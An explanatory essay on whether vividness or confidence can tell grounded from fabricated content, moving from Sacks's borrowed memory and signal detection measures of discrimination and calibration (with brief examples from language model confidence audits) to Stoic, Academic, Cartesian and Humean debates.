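# Can confidence or vividness distinguish grounded from fabricated content?

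## What the question asks and how a signal can be tested

People often have to judge whether something in their minds came from where it seems to have come from. Someone who remembers locking the front door this morning may have locked it or only imagined doing so, and the two can feel the same. Since antiquity, philosophers have asked whether some internal mark, such as an experience's vividness or the certainty that accompanies it, distinguishes the two. Psychologists later studied the question in experiments. Computer scientists now ask a version of it about language models, programs that generate text and sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations.

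In *On Memory*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks compared two vivid childhood memories, one of which turned out not to be his own. His memoir had described two bombs that fell near his family's London house in the winter of 1940–1941. One landed in the next garden and failed to explode, and the whole street tiptoed away in the dark for fear of setting it off. The other, a thermite bomb, burned behind the house while his father worked a pump and his brothers fetched water. After the memoir came out, his brother Michael confirmed the unexploded bomb but said that Sacks had never seen the thermite fire. Both boys were away at boarding school that night, and an older brother, David, had described it in a letter. In the memory of the unexploded bomb, Sacks could feel himself shivering, a small boy looking up at the adults. He looked for a flaw in the memory of the fire that would show it came from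 words, but it was just as clear and detailed, and it still felt like his own after he knew that it was not.

### Source and truth

Content is grounded when the source it seems to come from produced it, whether that source is an object in view, a past event or a fact once learned. It is fabricated when that source did not produce it but the person or system treats or presents it as if it had. Calling content fabricated does not imply that anyone lied. Sacks's memory of the unexploded bomb is grounded, while his memory of the fire is fabricated, because it seems to come from watching the fire but came from reading about it.

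The memory was also true, at least in outline. Both bombs fell, as Undark's *‘River of Consciousness’* notes in an account of Sacks's last essays, but he witnessed only one of them. Where content came from is therefore a separate question from whether it is correct, and this distinction matters for defining confabulation. Confabulation is the sincere production of false or unfounded content, most familiar from patients who fill gaps in memory with invented episodes. Most medical definitions require the content to be false. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, the philosopher Sven Bernecker (2017) instead defines a confabulated memory as one that does not depend in the right way on what the person earlier experienced. He borrows the imagined case of a patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life and, when asked his age, happens to give the right number. Under Bernecker's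 definition, this correct answer is still a confabulation.

Grounded content can be wrong, too. A straight stick half under water looks bent, even though that appearance comes from the stick. In memory, people who have studied a list of related words often remember a related word that was not on it. The philosopher Sarah Robins calls this misremembering, because the person has kept information from the real list and still gets it wrong. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016) examines her scheme and defends a rival account, the simulation theory, which holds that remembering is a way of imagining the past and can succeed with no information kept from the event, provided that the process producing it is reliable. On that account, the line between memory and confabulation depends on how reliable the process generally is, not on the causal history of the single item. The two accounts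 disagree about borderline cases, but both count a patient's report of a meeting that never took place as confabulation.

The difference between an answer's source and its truth matters in experiments because experimenters usually score answers as right or wrong, which is easier to check than where they came from. A lucky guess is then scored the same as knowledge. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a guide to measuring how well people judge their own performance, describes the extreme case: someone who performs a two-choice task at chance gets half the answers right by luck, and no amount of introspection could identify which ones. So a signal that fails to separate right from wrong answers may still separate knowledge from guesswork fairly well.

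### Vividness, confidence and felt certainty

Vividness is how strong, detailed or lifelike an experience, image or memory is to the person who has it. Confidence is a person's or system's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. Researchers can ask for it or measure it from the system's workings. Felt certainty is the experience of being sure, with or without good grounds. Any of the three can occur without the other two, though people treat them as the same thing in everyday talk.

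Vividness, confidence and felt certainty can each occur without the other two. The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a small child. *Unringing the bell* recounts that he learned as an adult that she had made the story up. He could still picture the scene, but had neither confidence nor certainty that it had happened. Fleming and Lau give blindsight as an example of confidence alone. People with this condition have damage to the brain's visual areas and can respond correctly to things they report not seeing. Some develop a hunch that something is there, and though they are far from sure, such hunches can track which of their answers are right better than chance. A quiz player has felt certainty alone if she feels sure of a date but pictures nothing, and would bet on it only at even odds because she has often been wrong when she felt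 that way.

Experimental evidence also suggests that vividness and confidence can vary separately. According to *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, earlier research found that perceptual detail and a sense of reliving predicted how strongly people recollected an event but not how firmly they believed it had happened. Judgments of plausibility predicted belief but not recollection. For example, most people firmly believe they had a first birthday party but remember nothing of it. A finding about vividness therefore may not apply to confidence, though the two often occur together. Fleming and Lau note that a person who vividly hallucinates a target may reasonably report high confidence in having seen it.

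### Three claims about a signal

A defender of vividness or confidence as a signal could claim that the signal guarantees truth. She could claim that it gives some justification for believing the content, which other evidence may outweigh. Or she could claim that content with the signal is more often grounded than content without it.

A single false item that carries a mark refutes the claim that the mark guarantees truth, but only if it is the same mark the claim's defender had in mind. She can therefore reply that Sacks did not look closely enough, or that vividness was the wrong feature and a finer one would have shown his memory of the fire to be false. David Hume claimed no such guarantee. He made liveliness the mark of memory and belief, but conceded that fever and madness can also give it to mere ideas.

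The claim about justification is harder to test by counting. Bernecker distinguishes infallibilism, on which no belief can be both justified and false, from fallibilism, on which some can. For an infallibilist, a signal that justifies belief has to guarantee truth, so the two claims become one. Most philosophers of knowledge are fallibilists, because ordinary evidence rarely guarantees truth. A fallibilist can allow that Sacks had good reason to trust his memory of the fire until Michael spoke, but she must still explain why a vivid memory should count as a reason at all. Some would say it counts because vivid memories are mostly accurate, which makes justification depend on how often such memories are right. Others would say that a person whose memory always deceived her, and who had no hint of it, would still be reasonable to trust it.

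We can test whether a signal raises the odds that an answer is correct by counting right and wrong answers, and a signal can raise those odds without guaranteeing correctness. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, reports that when one model, Jev, gave a confidence of 0.97 or more, 6 of its 819 answers in Portuguese and 5 of its 862 answers in English were wrong. With an error rate below 1%, confidence that high is very good evidence that an answer is correct, but it is not proof.

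### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks grounded items above fabricated ones. The standard tools for measuring it come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgments made on noisy evidence. These tools require both grounded and fabricated items. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, later sees the same 25 again, and says she has seen each one before. She gets a perfect score, but so would someone with no memory at all who says yes to every face. The test can distinguish them only if it also includes new faces. Collections of vivid false memories have the same defect as evidence, because they don't show how often true memories are vivid.

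The theory assumes that each face evokes a feeling of familiarity, stronger on average for old faces than for new, with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of feeling at which a person begins to answer "old", and the measure c gives its distance from the midpoint between the averages, with negative values for people who say "old" readily. Let H be the hit rate (the share of old faces that get the answer "old"), F the false-alarm rate (the share of new faces that get it), and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then:

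d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the encyclopedia's example, a balanced participant has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and a participant who says "old" more freely has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memory is about equally good. They differ in c, which is 0 for the balanced participant and about −1 for the other, who needs less familiarity before saying "old". With equal numbers of old and new faces, this difference in c leaves the balanced participant right 84% of the time and the other 74%.

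Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that d′ is free of this kind of bias only if familiarity is normally distributed with the same spread for old and new items, and that the equal spread is often doubtful. Another measure, the AUROC, avoids those assumptions. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lax. It equals the chance that a random item of one class scores above a random item of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, where the classes are right and wrong answers, the systems had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96.

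The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence rating would leave it unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because language models' self-reported confidence percentages are often poorly scaled.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level. A system that attaches 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to throw out, because the right and wrong ones carry the same number. Its AUROC is 0.5. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a constant 60% to make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and they recommend that researchers who want to reduce hallucination in language models prioritize discrimination over calibration.

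The reverse can happen as well. Fleming and Lau describe a person who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and who rates every right answer 90% likely and every wrong one 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her record, yet every right answer outranks every wrong one and her AUROC is 1. A common summary measure, the Brier score, hides this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and it breaks down as follows:

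Brier score = O + C − R

Here O depends only on the share of right answers, C is the calibration error, and R, the resolution, grows as the share of right answers differs more between confidence levels. Her score is 0.262. Someone with the same record who said "60%" every time would get a better score, 0.24, despite having no idea which answers were wrong. But once she learns her record, she can easily correct her calibration by reading 90% as "right" and 80% as "wrong". Relabelling can't help the person who always says 60%, because their right and wrong answers all have the same label.

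Real signals show milder versions of this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence, a measure taken from their internal workings, and a behavioural measure based on consensus among answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043 respectively. These gaps were too close to separate statistically, although each came from a somewhat different set of questions. The consensus measure still had more than double the resolution of stated confidence.

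### Base rates

A signal's usefulness depends on both its discrimination and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are grounded. Suppose that 90% of grounded items and 20% of fabricated ones come with high confidence. This two-level signal has an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues find in published tests of language models on realistic factual questions. We can see the effect of the base rate by applying the signal to two batches of 1,000 items with different base rates.

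| | 800 grounded, 200 fabricated | 200 grounded, 800 fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, grounded | 720 | 180 |
| High confidence, fabricated | 40 | 160 |
| Grounded share of high-confidence items | 94.7% | 52.9% |
| Low confidence, grounded | 80 | 20 |
| Low confidence, fabricated | 160 | 640 |
| Grounded share of low-confidence items | 33.3% | 3.0% |

In the mostly grounded batch, 720 of the 760 high-confidence items (about 95%) are grounded, so a person who trusted them all would seldom be wrong. In the mostly fabricated batch, only 180 of 340 (about 53%) are grounded. The signal is equally informative in both batches. High confidence is 4.5 times as common among grounded items as among fabricated ones (90% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds that an item is grounded by 4.5, from 4 to 1 up to 18 to 1 in the first batch and from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 8 in the second. For 95% of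 the high-confidence items in the mostly fabricated batch to be grounded, only about 1.2% of fabricated items could have high confidence, instead of 20%.

Calibration changes with the base rate even when discrimination does not. Someone who learned on the mostly grounded batch to call high confidence "95%" would be well calibrated there and badly overconfident on the other batch. In practice, people seldom know which batch they are drawing from. In the version of his essay that The New York Review of Books printed in 2013, Sacks suggested that people are especially likely to mistake borrowed experiences for their own in their earliest memories. He had a scar from a dog bite at age two and an intense memory of the bite, but he could not say whether he remembered it or had heard the story. If he was right about early memories, a vivid scene from the age of two deserves less trust than an equally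 vivid one from last week.

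## The Stoic and Cartesian search for an experience that cannot be false

If fabricated items never carried a particular signal, every item with that signal would be grounded, whatever the base rates. The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought that some experiences have a feature that no false experience shares. Their opponents in Plato's Academy argued for more than two centuries that no experience has such a feature.

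Much of the argument survives in Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue of 45 BC translated by H. Rackham in 1933 and also available in English as *Academic Questions*. The Roman general Lucullus defends the Stoic view of knowledge as he had heard the philosopher Antiochus teach it, and Cicero replies for the Academy. The other main source is Sextus Empiricus, a physician and sceptic who wrote around AD 200.

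### The cognitive impression

For the Stoics, an impression is a thought that presents itself to the mind, such as the thought that the animal ahead is a horse. Believing it is a further step, which they called assent. Frede (1987), in *Essays in Ancient Philosophy*, explains that they wanted some impressions to be immune from error because they held that a wise person has no false beliefs and that nature must have made such wisdom possible. Only a superhuman mind could sort every true impression from every false one, so they proposed that one class of impressions cannot be false and that the human mind can tell this class from the rest. Someone who accepts only these impressions, and what they support, will miss many truths but never believe a falsehood. In signal detection terms, she has a low hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero.

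The Stoics called these impressions kataleptic, from a Greek word for grasping, and English writers usually call them cognitive. An impression is cognitive if:

1. it comes from what is;
2. it is stamped and impressed in exact accordance with what is;
3. it is such that it could not come from what is not.

On the simplest reading, which Hankinson adopts in *Stoic Epistemology*, the first clause excludes impressions that have no object behind them, such as the visions of madmen. Sextus gives an example that is harder to explain this way. In a fit of madness, Heracles mistook his own children for those of his enemy Eurystheus. The children were real and in front of him, yet Sextus classes the impression as one that came from what is not. Frede concludes that everything in a cognitive impression has to come from the object, whereas Heracles' own mind supplied the idea that the children were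 Eurystheus'. Sedley, in *A Definição de Zenão da Phantasia Kataleptike*, argues that Zeno meant "from" in a representational sense and that later Stoics turned the clause into a claim about causes. On the causal reading, a cognitive impression is at least grounded, because the thing it seems to come from produced it.

The second clause excludes impressions that are true but blurred. A woman who sees a friend through fog may correctly think it is him, because he is there, without having a cognitive impression. Frede takes the clause to require that the impression be clear and distinct. With a clear impression, the perceiver has no difficulty telling what the object is like. Someone who sees an octagonal tower in good light has a clear impression that it is octagonal, while someone who has read about the tower can think it is octagonal without having a clear impression of it. A distinct impression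 is so detailed that only the object it came from fits it. For vision, Sextus lists five things that have to be in order: the eye, the object, the object's position, the way the impression comes about, and the perceiver's state of mind.

Cicero reports that Zeno began with only these two clauses. Arcesilaus, who led the Academy, then asked what would follow if a true impression could be just like a false one. Zeno saw that nobody could then grasp anything, so he added the third clause to exclude such impressions. Arcesilaus agreed that the definition needed this clause, but tried to show that no impression satisfies it.

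The Stoic definition needed its third clause because the first two guarantee truth only trivially. They reserve the term "cognitive" for accurate impressions, so no cognitive impression can be false, but this doesn't help anyone tell which impressions are accurate. The third clause adds that cognitive impressions have a character that other impressions lack. Sacks's memory of the unexploded bomb came from the event and represented it well, so it would meet the memory equivalent of the first two clauses. It would fail the third, since his memory of the fire had the same character but came from a letter.

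### The argument from indistinguishable impressions

Cicero sets out the Academic case as a single argument, in which grasping an impression means accepting it as something that could not be false.

1. Some impressions are true and others are false.
2. Nobody can grasp a false impression.
3. For every true impression, there could be a false one exactly like it.
4. If two impressions do not differ, nobody can grasp one of them and be unable to grasp the other.
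5. So nobody can grasp any impression.

The conclusion follows, and the Stoics accepted every premise except the third. Epicurus would have rejected the first, because he held that all sense impressions are true. The Academics did not have to believe the premises, because they were arguing from what the Stoics conceded to show that the Stoics could not defend their own theory.

Lucullus objects that the first premise contradicts the third, because anyone who says that some impressions are false must be able to tell them from the true ones. Cicero replies that the Academics notice that some things are true and others false. They deny only that any impression has a mark that makes it certain whether it is true. Similarly, a person can discover that a tenth of the coins in a town are forgeries without being able to pick them out by looking.

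The Academics stated the third premise in a stronger and a weaker form. Sometimes they said that the false impression would be exactly like the true one, and sometimes that the two might differ but the perceiver could not tell. The weaker form is much easier to support with examples, but the fourth premise must then also cover impressions that differ in a way the perceiver can't detect.

Their first group of examples involves things that look alike, such as twins, eggs, and the marks one signet ring leaves in several pieces of wax. Suppose Socrates has a twin you have never heard of. You see Socrates in good light and think "this is Socrates". He leaves, the twin takes his place, and you think the same thing again because your impression seems the same in every respect. Your second thought is false, so your first impression was of a kind that can be false, even though nothing was wrong with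 the light, your eyes or your mind.

Lucullus answers that no two things are exactly alike, a principle already settled in Stoic physics before the Academics brought up twins. Strangers could not tell apart the Servilii, a famous pair of Roman twins, but their family could. He adds that people on Delos who kept many hens could look at an egg and say which hen had laid it. A wise man who cannot yet distinguish two similar things withholds assent until he has learned to do so through practice.

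Mothers and poultry keepers show that practice improves discrimination, sometimes far beyond what an outsider would believe. But the third clause leaves no room for even a rare mistake. It also makes the status of an impression depend on things the perceiver may know nothing about. If you could not tell Socrates from his twin, then on the Stoic view your impression that this was Socrates was confused, even if it seemed clear and the twin never turned up. Frede accepts this consequence and points out that the Stoics never denied that people mistake other impressions for cognitive ones.

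A story in Diogenes Laertius, the ancient biographer of the philosophers, illustrates the difficulty. King Ptolemy served wax pomegranates to the Stoic Sphaerus, who was deceived, and the king announced that he had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to the claim that it was reasonable to think they were pomegranates. The reply saves the theory, but it implies that Stoics sometimes act on something less than a cognitive impression.

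### Dreams and madness

Dreams and madness are closer to fabricated content than the case of twins is, because the mind produces the whole scene rather than misidentifying a real object. In Cicero's account, the Academics argue that a person can shiver and turn pale either because something frightening has appeared or because of a disturbance in his own mind, and the shivering is the same either way. Likewise, if the mind can set itself in motion, as it does in imagination and dreams, it might produce an impression that is the same as one from outside. Sextus adds evidence from behaviour. Thirsty people enjoy drinking from a spring in a dream, frightened dreamers cry out, and Heracles, in his madness, shot his own children, whom he saw as his enemy's, just as he would have shot the real ones.

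Lucullus replies that dreams lack the clarity of waking perception and that we dismiss them as soon as we wake. The poet Ennius wrote that Homer seemed to stand before him in a dream, but after a walk with his neighbour Galba, he would not have said that he had seemed to be walking with Galba. Lucullus adds that drunk people hesitate and assent more feebly than sober ones, and that people going mad often say at the onset that they are seeing things that are not there.

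Cicero answers later in the dialogue that nobody disputes what people think of their dreams after waking, and that the question is how the dreams looked while they lasted. Lucullus had anticipated this objection and replied that sleepers' minds and senses are not as sound as those of people who are awake. That is probably true, and it has some force. A sleeper's failure to notice that he is asleep does not show that a waking person cannot tell that she is awake, just as a drunk man's inability to walk a line does not show that sober people can't. But the reply relies on the condition of the person rather than on the impression itself. She could use this evidence only if she already knew that her mind was sound, and Heracles presumably believed that his was while he was mad.

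Lucullus also says that if sane and mad people had the same impressions, nobody could be sure of his own sanity. He presents this conclusion as absurd, but an Academic could accept it.

### A mark that is felt or a mark that works unnoticed

Whether dreams refute the Stoics depends on what sort of mark they had in mind. On one reading, the mark is a special clarity that a person can notice in the experience itself. The Stoics must then say that no dream or hallucination ever has that clarity, which people who have had very lifelike dreams tend to reject.

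Frede defends a different reading, on which the mark is a causal feature of the impression. It makes the mind respond in a distinctive way, even if the person is unaware of it. He points out that "discriminate" has two senses. A wine merchant may sort bottles by reading their labels, but people can also treat others differently because of an accent without realising they have noticed it. On this view, cognitive impressions draw the mind's assent in the second way. Lucullus compares the mind to the pan of a balance, which has to sink when someone puts weights in it.

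Frede has several reasons for attributing this view to the Stoics. They thought that children form the concepts of a tree or the colour green from cognitive impressions, without choosing which impressions to use. If people had to inspect each impression for the mark, they would need a guarantee that they had found it, then a guarantee of that guarantee, and so on. And the Stoics never named the mark as the test of truth, though we would expect them to have done so if they thought people could look for it. Frede concludes that clarity is an objective fact about an impression, like having an unobstructed view, and that a feeling of conviction is at best a symptom of it.

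This reading makes the theory much easier to defend against the objection from dreams. A madman's inability to tell the two kinds of impression apart now shows only that he is unaware of how they differ. Frede suggests that even mad people generally react differently to the two kinds, and that failing to do so is a sign of how disordered the mind has become.

However, if a cognitive impression and a false one can feel the same to someone and lead him to do the same thing, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the defence's claim that they differ. According to Stoic physics, any change in the conditions that produce an impression changes the impression. This gave the Stoics a reason to expect a difference, but it does not show that the mind always responds to that difference. Sextus describes a case in which the mind did not respond. Menelaus, sailing home from Troy with a phantom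 he took for his wife Helen, landed in Egypt and met the real Helen. He saw her plainly but refused to believe she was Helen, because he was sure he had left Helen on the ship. Later Stoics therefore said that a cognitive impression compels assent only if there is no obstacle.

The causal reading is also of little use to someone in doubt, because she may be in a state that could not be false and still have no way to establish that she is. Frede says that the Stoics thought people could get better at judging which of their impressions were cognitive, but he grants that these judgments are as fallible as any others. Modern philosophers have developed these ideas as disjunctivism, the view that true and false experiences can differ in kind while seeming alike, and externalism about justification, the view that a belief can be justified even if its holder can't verify that it is.

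### Carneades' tested impressions

The Academics had to explain how anyone could live without cognitive impressions. Carneades, who led the school in the second century BC, distinguished whether anyone can grasp an impression from whether it is persuasive, two questions that the Stoics had treated as one. His word for persuasive was *pithanos*, which Cicero translated as *probabilis*, though Carneades attached no numbers to it. Cicero gives the example of a wise man who boards a ship for Puteoli, four miles away, with a reliable crew, a good helmsman and calm weather. It is reasonable for him to go even though he does not know that he will arrive.

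Sextus describes three grades of impression. The first is a persuasive impression, which strikes a person as true with some force. The second is also unreversed, meaning that nothing else she perceives or believes conflicts with it. Impressions come in groups, so someone who takes a man for Socrates also has impressions of his height, colouring, way of talking and cloak, any of which might conflict with the identification. The highest grade is an impression she has also tested by examining each of these in turn, along with the distance, the light, her eyesight and her state of mind.

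In Sextus' example, a man enters a dark room, mistakes a coil of rope for a snake, and jumps over it. He looks back, sees that it hasn't moved, and begins to think that it isn't a snake. But snakes are sometimes sluggish in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick, and he concludes that it is a rope only when it still doesn't move. How thoroughly to test an impression depends on what is at stake and how much time there is. A persuasive impression is enough for small matters, and someone running from enemies can't stop to test his impression that more of them are waiting in a ditch.

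According to Sextus, Carneades thought that persuasive impressions are true for the most part, and that it would be a mistake to distrust them because of the few that are false. He offered a method for improving the odds that an impression is true, but did not claim that even a tested impression always is.

In the mostly fabricated batch described earlier, about 53% of the items accepted on a single signal were grounded. By a rough calculation, a second check of the same quality would raise that to 84%, and a third to 96%. These figures assume that the checks fail independently, which they will not do if the same fault affects all of them. For example, a dreamer can dream that he prods the rope, and Menelaus rejected the truth because he tested what he saw against a false belief.

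Lucullus thought the scheme incoherent. He argued that if true and false impressions share a mark, the mark cannot indicate truth, and that nobody can recognise what resembles the truth without knowing what the truth is like. The first half of this objection is mistaken. A mark can indicate truth if it is more common among true impressions, just as smoke is evidence of fire even though it sometimes occurs without fire. The second half is harder to answer. To find out whether persuasive impressions are usually true, someone has to compare them with the facts, which she can access only through more impressions. Carneades could let later impressions correct earlier ones, as the man with the rope does, but he could not check them against anything other than impressions.

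The two sides may have been closer than they sounded. Cicero says he would have no serious quarrel with a philosopher who held that people can grasp true impressions, without adding that these impressions could not have been false. The physician Galen went further and called the disagreement merely verbal, since in practice everyone relied on clear perception and checked it when necessary.

### Clear and distinct perception

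René Descartes revived the search in his *Meditations* (1641) and looked for the mark mainly in the intellect instead of the senses. He starts close to the Academics' position. He is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, and it seems mad to doubt it, but he has often been convinced of such things while asleep in bed. He deliberately stretches out his hand and thinks that nothing this distinct happens in sleep. Then he remembers that similar thoughts have deceived him in dreams. He finds no sure sign in the experience that distinguishes waking from sleep, so any particular thing his senses now present could be part of a dream. Thomas Hobbes, one of the first readers to send him objections, complained that this was ancient material.

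Descartes holds that two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep, so the possibility that he is dreaming does not make him doubt it. To doubt it, he supposes that a sufficiently powerful God has made him go wrong even in simple sums. His belief that he exists survives this doubt, because he must exist to be deceived. He finds that this belief is certain only because he perceives it clearly and distinctly, and he proposes the general rule that whatever he perceives in this way is true.

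Descartes defines clear and distinct perception in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). A perception is clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, as a thing is clear to the eye when it is in view and acts on the eye strongly enough. It is distinct when it is clear and also so sharply separated from everything else that it contains nothing unclear. A severe pain is clear but often not distinct, because people mix the sensation with an obscure judgment that something like it exists in the injured part of the body. Few experiences are more vivid than severe pain, so by these definitions vividness, which Hume later emphasized, does not by itself show that a perception is true.

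The philosopher Pierre Gassendi objected that everyone thinks he clearly and distinctly perceives the opinions he defends, and that people have died for contradictory opinions. He said we need a method for telling when we are mistaken in thinking that a perception is clear and distinct. Descartes answered that he had given one, which was to set aside preconceived opinions and work through ideas in order. He added that Gassendi had not shown that these stubborn people really perceived clearly what they asserted. Like the Stoic reply about twins, this answer keeps the rule by denying that the false cases ever had the mark, so an honest person who thinks her perception is clear and distinct still has to wonder whether it is.

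### The Cartesian circle

The possibility of a deceiving God still left the rule open to doubt, so Descartes tried to prove that God exists and is no deceiver. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that this reasoning was circular, because we can be sure that God exists only by clearly and distinctly perceiving it, yet we need God's existence to be sure that what we clearly and distinctly perceive is true.

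Descartes replied that he had distinguished what we are perceiving clearly now from what we remember having perceived clearly before. While we attend to a proof, we cannot doubt it and need no guarantee. Once our attention moves on, we remember only that we had a proof, and a doubt about our own nature can arise. Knowing that God is no deceiver removes this later doubt. But the *Meditations* seem to raise the doubt even about truths too simple to need remembering, such as that two plus three is five. Being unable to doubt something while attending to it also does not guarantee that it is true.

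A second reply accepts that gap. Answering other objections, Descartes wrote that if we are so firmly convinced of something that we could never have any reason to doubt it, we have all the certainty we could reasonably want. He did not mind if someone imagined that the same thing might appear false to God or an angel. Harry Frankfurt offered a similar interpretation in *Demons, Dreamers, and Madmen* (1970), arguing that the proof about God shows that reason, properly used, gives no grounds for distrusting reason. That argument is not circular, but it establishes only that our clearest beliefs support one another, and a consistent set of beliefs can be false.

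James Van Cleve offered another way out in a 1979 article on the circle. He argued that a person can be certain of something whenever she perceives it clearly, without yet being certain of the rule that whatever she perceives clearly is true. She would then be certain of the proof's premises simply because she perceives them clearly, and she would reach the rule later as a conclusion. Frede's Stoics escape their regress in much the same way, because the mark has its effect before anyone judges that it is present. But both escapes work only if clear perceptions really are trustworthy, which is what the doubter wanted to know.

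### Coherence with memory

At the end of the Sixth Meditation, Descartes calls his earlier doubts about dreams laughable because he now has a test for whether he is awake. Memory never links dreams with one another and with the rest of life as it links waking experiences. If a man suddenly appeared and vanished as people do in dreams, so that Descartes could not see where he had come from or gone, Descartes would reasonably take him for a ghost or something Descartes's own brain had made up. He is sure he is awake when he can see where things come from, and where and when they reach him, and can connect them without a break to the rest of his life. He relies on a God who does not deceive him, and he recommends checking with all the senses, memory and the intellect together.

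The test does not depend on vividness. The vanishing man might be as sharp and lifelike as anyone Descartes has met, but he fails the test because he does not fit with what came before and after. The test compares the experience of the moment with others, which takes time and a reliable memory. It does not provide the sure sign that Descartes had failed to find in that experience alone. The method is close to Carneades' second and third grades, though Descartes claims more certainty for it. He also closes with a similar allowance for haste, observing that the need to act does not always leave time for so careful a check.

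Hobbes asked whether someone could dream that his dream fitted with a long series of past events. Descartes conceded that he could, but said that the dreamer could not really connect the dream with his past and would recognise his mistake on waking. So a sense that everything fits can be part of the dream, and the correction comes afterwards, as it did in Lucullus' account of Ennius. Waking memory has the same weakness. Sacks's memory of the fire fitted well with his other memories of that winter, and his brother had to supply the fact that did not fit.

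## Hume on vividness, fever and madness

Descartes found no sure sign of waking in any single experience, so he relied on how experiences fit together. A century later, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740), David Hume returned to how experiences feel. He used one quality, which he called force and vivacity, or liveliness, to separate sensing from thinking, memory from imagination, and belief from fiction.

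### Impressions and ideas

In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of the *Treatise*, Hume divides everything present to the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear. Ideas are the faint images of them that people use in thinking. Someone who burns a finger has an impression of pain, and recalling it the next day, she has an idea of it. Hume expects every reader to recognise the difference between feeling and thinking, which he says lies in how forcefully and vividly each strikes the mind.

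In other respects, Hume thinks, ideas match impressions exactly only when they are simple, meaning that they have no parts. The single shade of red he pictures in the dark differs only in degree from the one he sees in sunshine. Ideas with parts can also match what he has seen. When he shuts his eyes and thinks of his room, his idea contains everything he saw there. But he can't picture all the streets of Paris in their right proportions, although he has seen the city, and he can picture a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, although he has never seen one.

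If the two reds have the same content, people can tell them apart only by their strength. The Paris example suggests another test, the amount of detail, since real streets contain more than anyone can imagine. Hume does not pursue it, and it would have been imperfect, because a glimpse of a street through fog contains very little detail.

### The concession in the *Treatise* and the *Enquiry*

Hume says that impressions and ideas are usually easy to tell apart, but that in particular instances they may come very close to each other. In sleep, a fever, madness or any very violent emotion, "our ideas may approach to our impressions". Some impressions are also "so faint and low, that we cannot distinguish them from our ideas".

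Hume says only that feverish ideas approach impressions, which leaves room for some remaining difference, but he says we cannot distinguish faint impressions from ideas. For example, a woman lying awake and listening for a knock at the door may be unable to say whether she heard one or imagined it. In the terms of signal detection theory, the strengths of impressions and ideas overlap, so no criterion based on strength can sort them perfectly.

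Hume thinks the overlap between impressions and ideas is small. He speaks of a near resemblance "in a few instances" and says that nobody would hesitate to put them in separate classes. He is claiming that vivacity usually distinguishes them, and a few feverish visions do not refute that. But his list of exceptions includes sleep, and a healthy person may dream every night, so the exceptions are rare only among waking experiences.

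Hume rewrote the passage for *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In its second section, *Of the Origin of Ideas*, he says that memory and imagination can copy a sensation so well that we could almost say we feel or see the object, but that they become too vivid to distinguish from sensations only in a mind disordered by disease or madness. He no longer lists sleep and violent emotion as exceptions, but he strengthens the exception that remains. In the *Treatise* he said that ideas may approach impressions, and he now allows that they can become completely indistinguishable from them. He also drops his earlier mention of faint impressions and writes instead that the most lively thought is still inferior to the dullest sensation.

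Taken literally, that sentence means that in healthy people every sensation is more vivid than every thought, so vividness would separate the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The woman listening for a knock is a counterexample, and psychologists have since tested in the laboratory whether people tell images from perceptions by a threshold of strength. The *Treatise* makes a weaker claim that is easier to believe. Hume does not explain why he later dropped sleep from his list of exceptions, but he may have agreed with Lucullus that dreams lack the clarity of waking perception.

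### What makes a perception an impression

Hume still calls a feverish patient's vivid idea an idea when the patient mistakes it for an impression, which suggests that something other than vividness makes it one. If being vivid enough made a perception an impression, a sufficiently vivid idea would be an impression, and the patient would have made no mistake for Hume to concede. Boehm (2013), in *The Normativity of Experience and Causal Belief in Hume's Treatise*, also concludes that force and vivacity do not define the two classes. She argues that Hume starts from the ordinary distinction between sensing and thinking and then attends to how each appears. On her reading, vivacity is good but fallible evidence that a perception is an impression.

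Some of Hume's wording counts against her. He says that the difference *consists* in degrees of force and liveliness, and in a footnote he says that "impression" refers only to the lively perceptions themselves and implies nothing about how they come about. If neither their liveliness nor their origin makes them impressions, it is hard to see what does.

Hume's copy principle offers an answer that he did not officially adopt. According to this principle, every simple idea, when it first appears, derives from a simple impression that it exactly resembles. Hume observes that simple ideas and simple impressions come in matching pairs too regularly for chance, so one kind must depend on the other. He concludes that impressions must be the causes because they come first. To give a child the idea of scarlet or orange, we show her the colour, and nobody tries to give her the sensation by making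 her think of it. People born blind or deaf lack the ideas as well as the sensations, and nobody can form a just idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

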